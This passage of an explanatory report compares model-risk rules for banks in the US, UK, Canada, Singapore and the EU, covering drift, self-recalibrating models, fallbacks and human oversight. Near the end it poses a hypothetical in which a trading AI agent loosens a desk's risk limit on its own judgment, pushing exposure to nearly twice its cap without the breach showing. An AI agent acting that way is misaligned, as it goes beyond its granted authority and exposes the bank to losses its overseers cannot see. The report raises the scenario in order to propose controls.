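| Results persistently outside the bank's thresholds | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "is warranted" | It "may be warranted" |
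| Recalibration | Needs independent review | No specific rule |
| Replacing a model | Test old and new forecasts against the same outcomes | No specific rule |
| Overrides | Record the reasons and track the results | No specific rule |
| Use before validation | Temporary exceptions, with deadlines and limits on use | Limits on use or closer monitoring, with no mention of a deadline |
| Power to restrict a model | Risk-control staff should have it | Reviewers need enough standing to bring about change |

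The change makes little difference for the desk's VaR model, because the capital rules still require the bank to count exceptions and apply a higher multiplier when there are too many. It matters more for models outside those rules, such as one that forecasts prices for a trading program.

The yearly review is probably the smallest loss, at least for fast markets. If the desk's volatility doubled at a random point in the year, the next review would be six months away on average, and by then a model that hadn't adjusted would have had about 15 exceptions.

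The advice on overrides was more useful. Under the 2011 guidance, frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently beat the model, suggested that the model needed revision. The old guidance also warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A trader whose VaR estimate is too low can hold more shares, so the bank shouldn't expect the trader to report the problem.

The omissions also include the 2011 guidance's recommendation to use early-warning measures for models whose outcomes take a long time to arrive, starting soon after a model enters use. This affects lenders, which could use early missed payments as a warning.

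Supporters of the change say the old guidance had become too rigid. The law firm Davis Polk writes that many saw it as overly prescriptive yet unclear in important places, and that examiners had long treated it as if it were law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already clarified in 2025 that the guidance didn't require small banks to validate models every year, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

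Flexibility can also improve supervision. Suppose a bank has 400 models, 40 of which carry most of its risk. Reviewing every model yearly takes 400 reviews a year. Reviewing those 40 every quarter and the rest every three years would take an average of only 280 a year, and the 40 riskiest models would be reviewed four times as often.

But a bank could also use the same freedom to do less. SR 26-2 puts less weight on the independence of reviewers, as Orrick points out, and makes rigour, rather than reporting lines, the test of validation. The 2011 text already called for banks to adapt their practices to their size and risks, so part of the rigidity came from examiners. Supervisors might have solved that problem by giving examiners clearer instructions, while keeping the advice on overrides and on testing old and new models side by side.

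### Britain, Canada and Singapore

In the UK, the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) applies to banks and large investment firms that have permission to calculate capital with their own models. It took effect on 17 May 2024.

Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has set broader expectations in *Guideline E-23*. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers all federally regulated financial institutions.

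The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and all forms of AI. The first part takes effect on 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that testing, monitoring and human control of AI systems belong to the second phase, so the parts most relevant to drift take effect last.

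| | UK (SS1/23) | Canada (E-23) | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers set in advance | Regular tests that lead to repairs | The firm defines thresholds, and a breach prompts a review | The 2025 draft asked for thresholds for AI risk |
| Models that recalibrate themselves | The firm assesses the sum of the changes over a long period | The firm defines when such a model has materially changed | General controls on monitoring and changes |
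| Fallback plans | Measures to remedy a model that performs badly | Contingency plans for deterioration, failure or loss of a model | Contingency plans, considered before a firm adopts third-party AI |
| Human authority | Escalation process | Escalation procedures and a designated approver | Human oversight and named people accountable for each system |

Canada is the most specific about triggers, but even there the firm chooses the numbers. Singapore's draft asked boards and senior managers to set thresholds and escalation procedures, according to Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). Some freedom makes sense, because a trading desk gets an outcome every day and a lender may wait a year. But a firm can choose a threshold that is too lenient. If the desk's bank started a review after ten exceptions instead of five, a doubling of volatility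 would trigger it after about 82 trading days instead of 41. A supervisor should therefore ask whether the bank has a threshold and how quickly it would detect a realistic change.

Self-adjusting models pose a different problem, because each change can be too small to need approval. Suppose a bank reviews any change of 10% or more, and its model lowers its own volatility estimate by 1% a day. No single step triggers a review, but after 50 trading days the estimate has fallen by 39%, and nobody has checked whether the lower figure is right. The desk's VaR drops from $2.33 million to $1.41 million, so under its $2.5 million cap the desk can now hold $178 million of shares instead of $107 million.

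In the UK, firms should assess the total effect of such changes over a long enough period to judge whether to intervene, according to KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023). In the example, comparing the model with the last version that staff reviewed would raise that question after 11 days. When firms in Canada asked how a model that is always changing could meet a requirement to approve modifications, OSFI replied that they should set their own criteria for a material change. A firm that measures each day's change separately might comply and still miss the slow decline.

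Canada has the most detailed provisions on fallbacks. Firms there should plan for a model that deteriorates, fails or becomes unavailable, and keep a retired model for a time as a benchmark or fallback. In the UK, independent reviewers should check whether adjustments to a model's output are adequate, according to a National Law Review summary. The PRA's *PS6/23*, the policy statement that accompanied the UK principles, recognises such adjustments as an important tool. In Singapore, a firm that can't reduce the risk of third-party AI to an acceptable level should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the AI.

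Neither SR 26-2 nor E-23 specifies whether a fallback should start automatically. A plan that relies on staff to start the fallback could therefore comply with both, even though 12 reviewers facing 240 alarms couldn't carry it out in time.

Requirements for human authority are also open to interpretation. The PRA made its expectations on escalation less prescriptive after consulting the industry, and OSFI bases the approver's required seniority on the model's risk rating. Setting the approver's seniority helps before a model enters use, but in a crisis someone must also be able to restrict the model immediately. Of the texts compared here, the withdrawn US guidance of 2011 was the clearest about giving staff that power. A general duty to have an escalation procedure wouldn't prevent a repeat of the nickel crisis at the London Metal Exchange, where night staff had little guidance on when to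 call a manager.

### Human oversight of credit scoring in the EU

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, a binding law, classes AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except when a firm uses it to detect fraud. VaR, margin and trading models aren't on the high-risk list.

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. The lender must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every loan, although EU data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect individuals.

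Oversight of single decisions can correct an obvious mistake but is a poor way to detect drift. Suppose a recession raises the default rate among approved borrowers from 3% to 6%. An officer who checks 100 approved applications would have to spot about three extra borrowers who will default but haven't yet. The lender has to monitor results across all its loans to see the change. The Act requires monitoring, but a bank can meet that duty by following the internal-governance rules in EU financial law.

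These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law entered into force six days earlier and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027.

### AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that plans and carries out a series of steps with little human direction. One on a trading desk might read the news, run the VaR model and place orders. SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but it still applies to other machine-learning models. Banks should use their general risk management to decide what controls an agent needs. In April 2026 the OCC announced that the three agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

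The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out the risks of AI agents themselves. It cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. The figure is weak evidence, since few people used such tools in 2021 and the lawsuits aren't specific to banks. But the complaint is fair, because a bank can deploy an agent before specific guidance exists.

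Singapore has gone further on AI agents. In March 2026, 24 banks, insurers and other firms completed a risk-management toolkit with MAS that covers agents, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). In July, MAS proposed safety checks before an agent carries out a task. CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) mentions uses in wealth management and client engagement, but not trading. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on what further guidance firms need. Canada's E-23 does not exclude agents. It defines a model broadly enough to include many of them, and it requires firms to have processes for handling autonomous decisions.

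Where model-risk guidance doesn't apply, the rules depend on what the agent does:

| Action by the agent | Rules that still apply |
|---|---|
| Sends orders to an exchange | Pre-trade limits in the US and EU, and the EU's kill-switch requirement |
| Runs the desk's VaR model | SR 26-2 covers the VaR model but not the agent |
| Makes a significant change to a model that sets capital | The bank needs its supervisor's approval |
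| Scores individual loan applicants in the EU | The AI Act's oversight duty, from December 2027 |
| Changes the desk's internal trading limit | Mainly the bank's own rules and its general duty to operate safely |

The last case is the weakest point. Suppose volatility has doubled and the desk is on a fallback limit of $54 million. An agent reads a reassuring headline, restores the limit to $100 million and buys $46 million of shares in normal-sized orders. Every order could pass the pre-trade checks, but the desk's true VaR would rise to $4.65 million, almost twice its cap. If the bank's VaR model hadn't caught up with the new volatility, the daily risk report wouldn't show the breach either.

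A bank can prevent this by giving the agent no more power than the analyst on duty, who can tighten the desk's limit but not loosen it. The bank should enforce that restriction in the system that controls the limit, because an instruction to the agent works only if the agent follows it.
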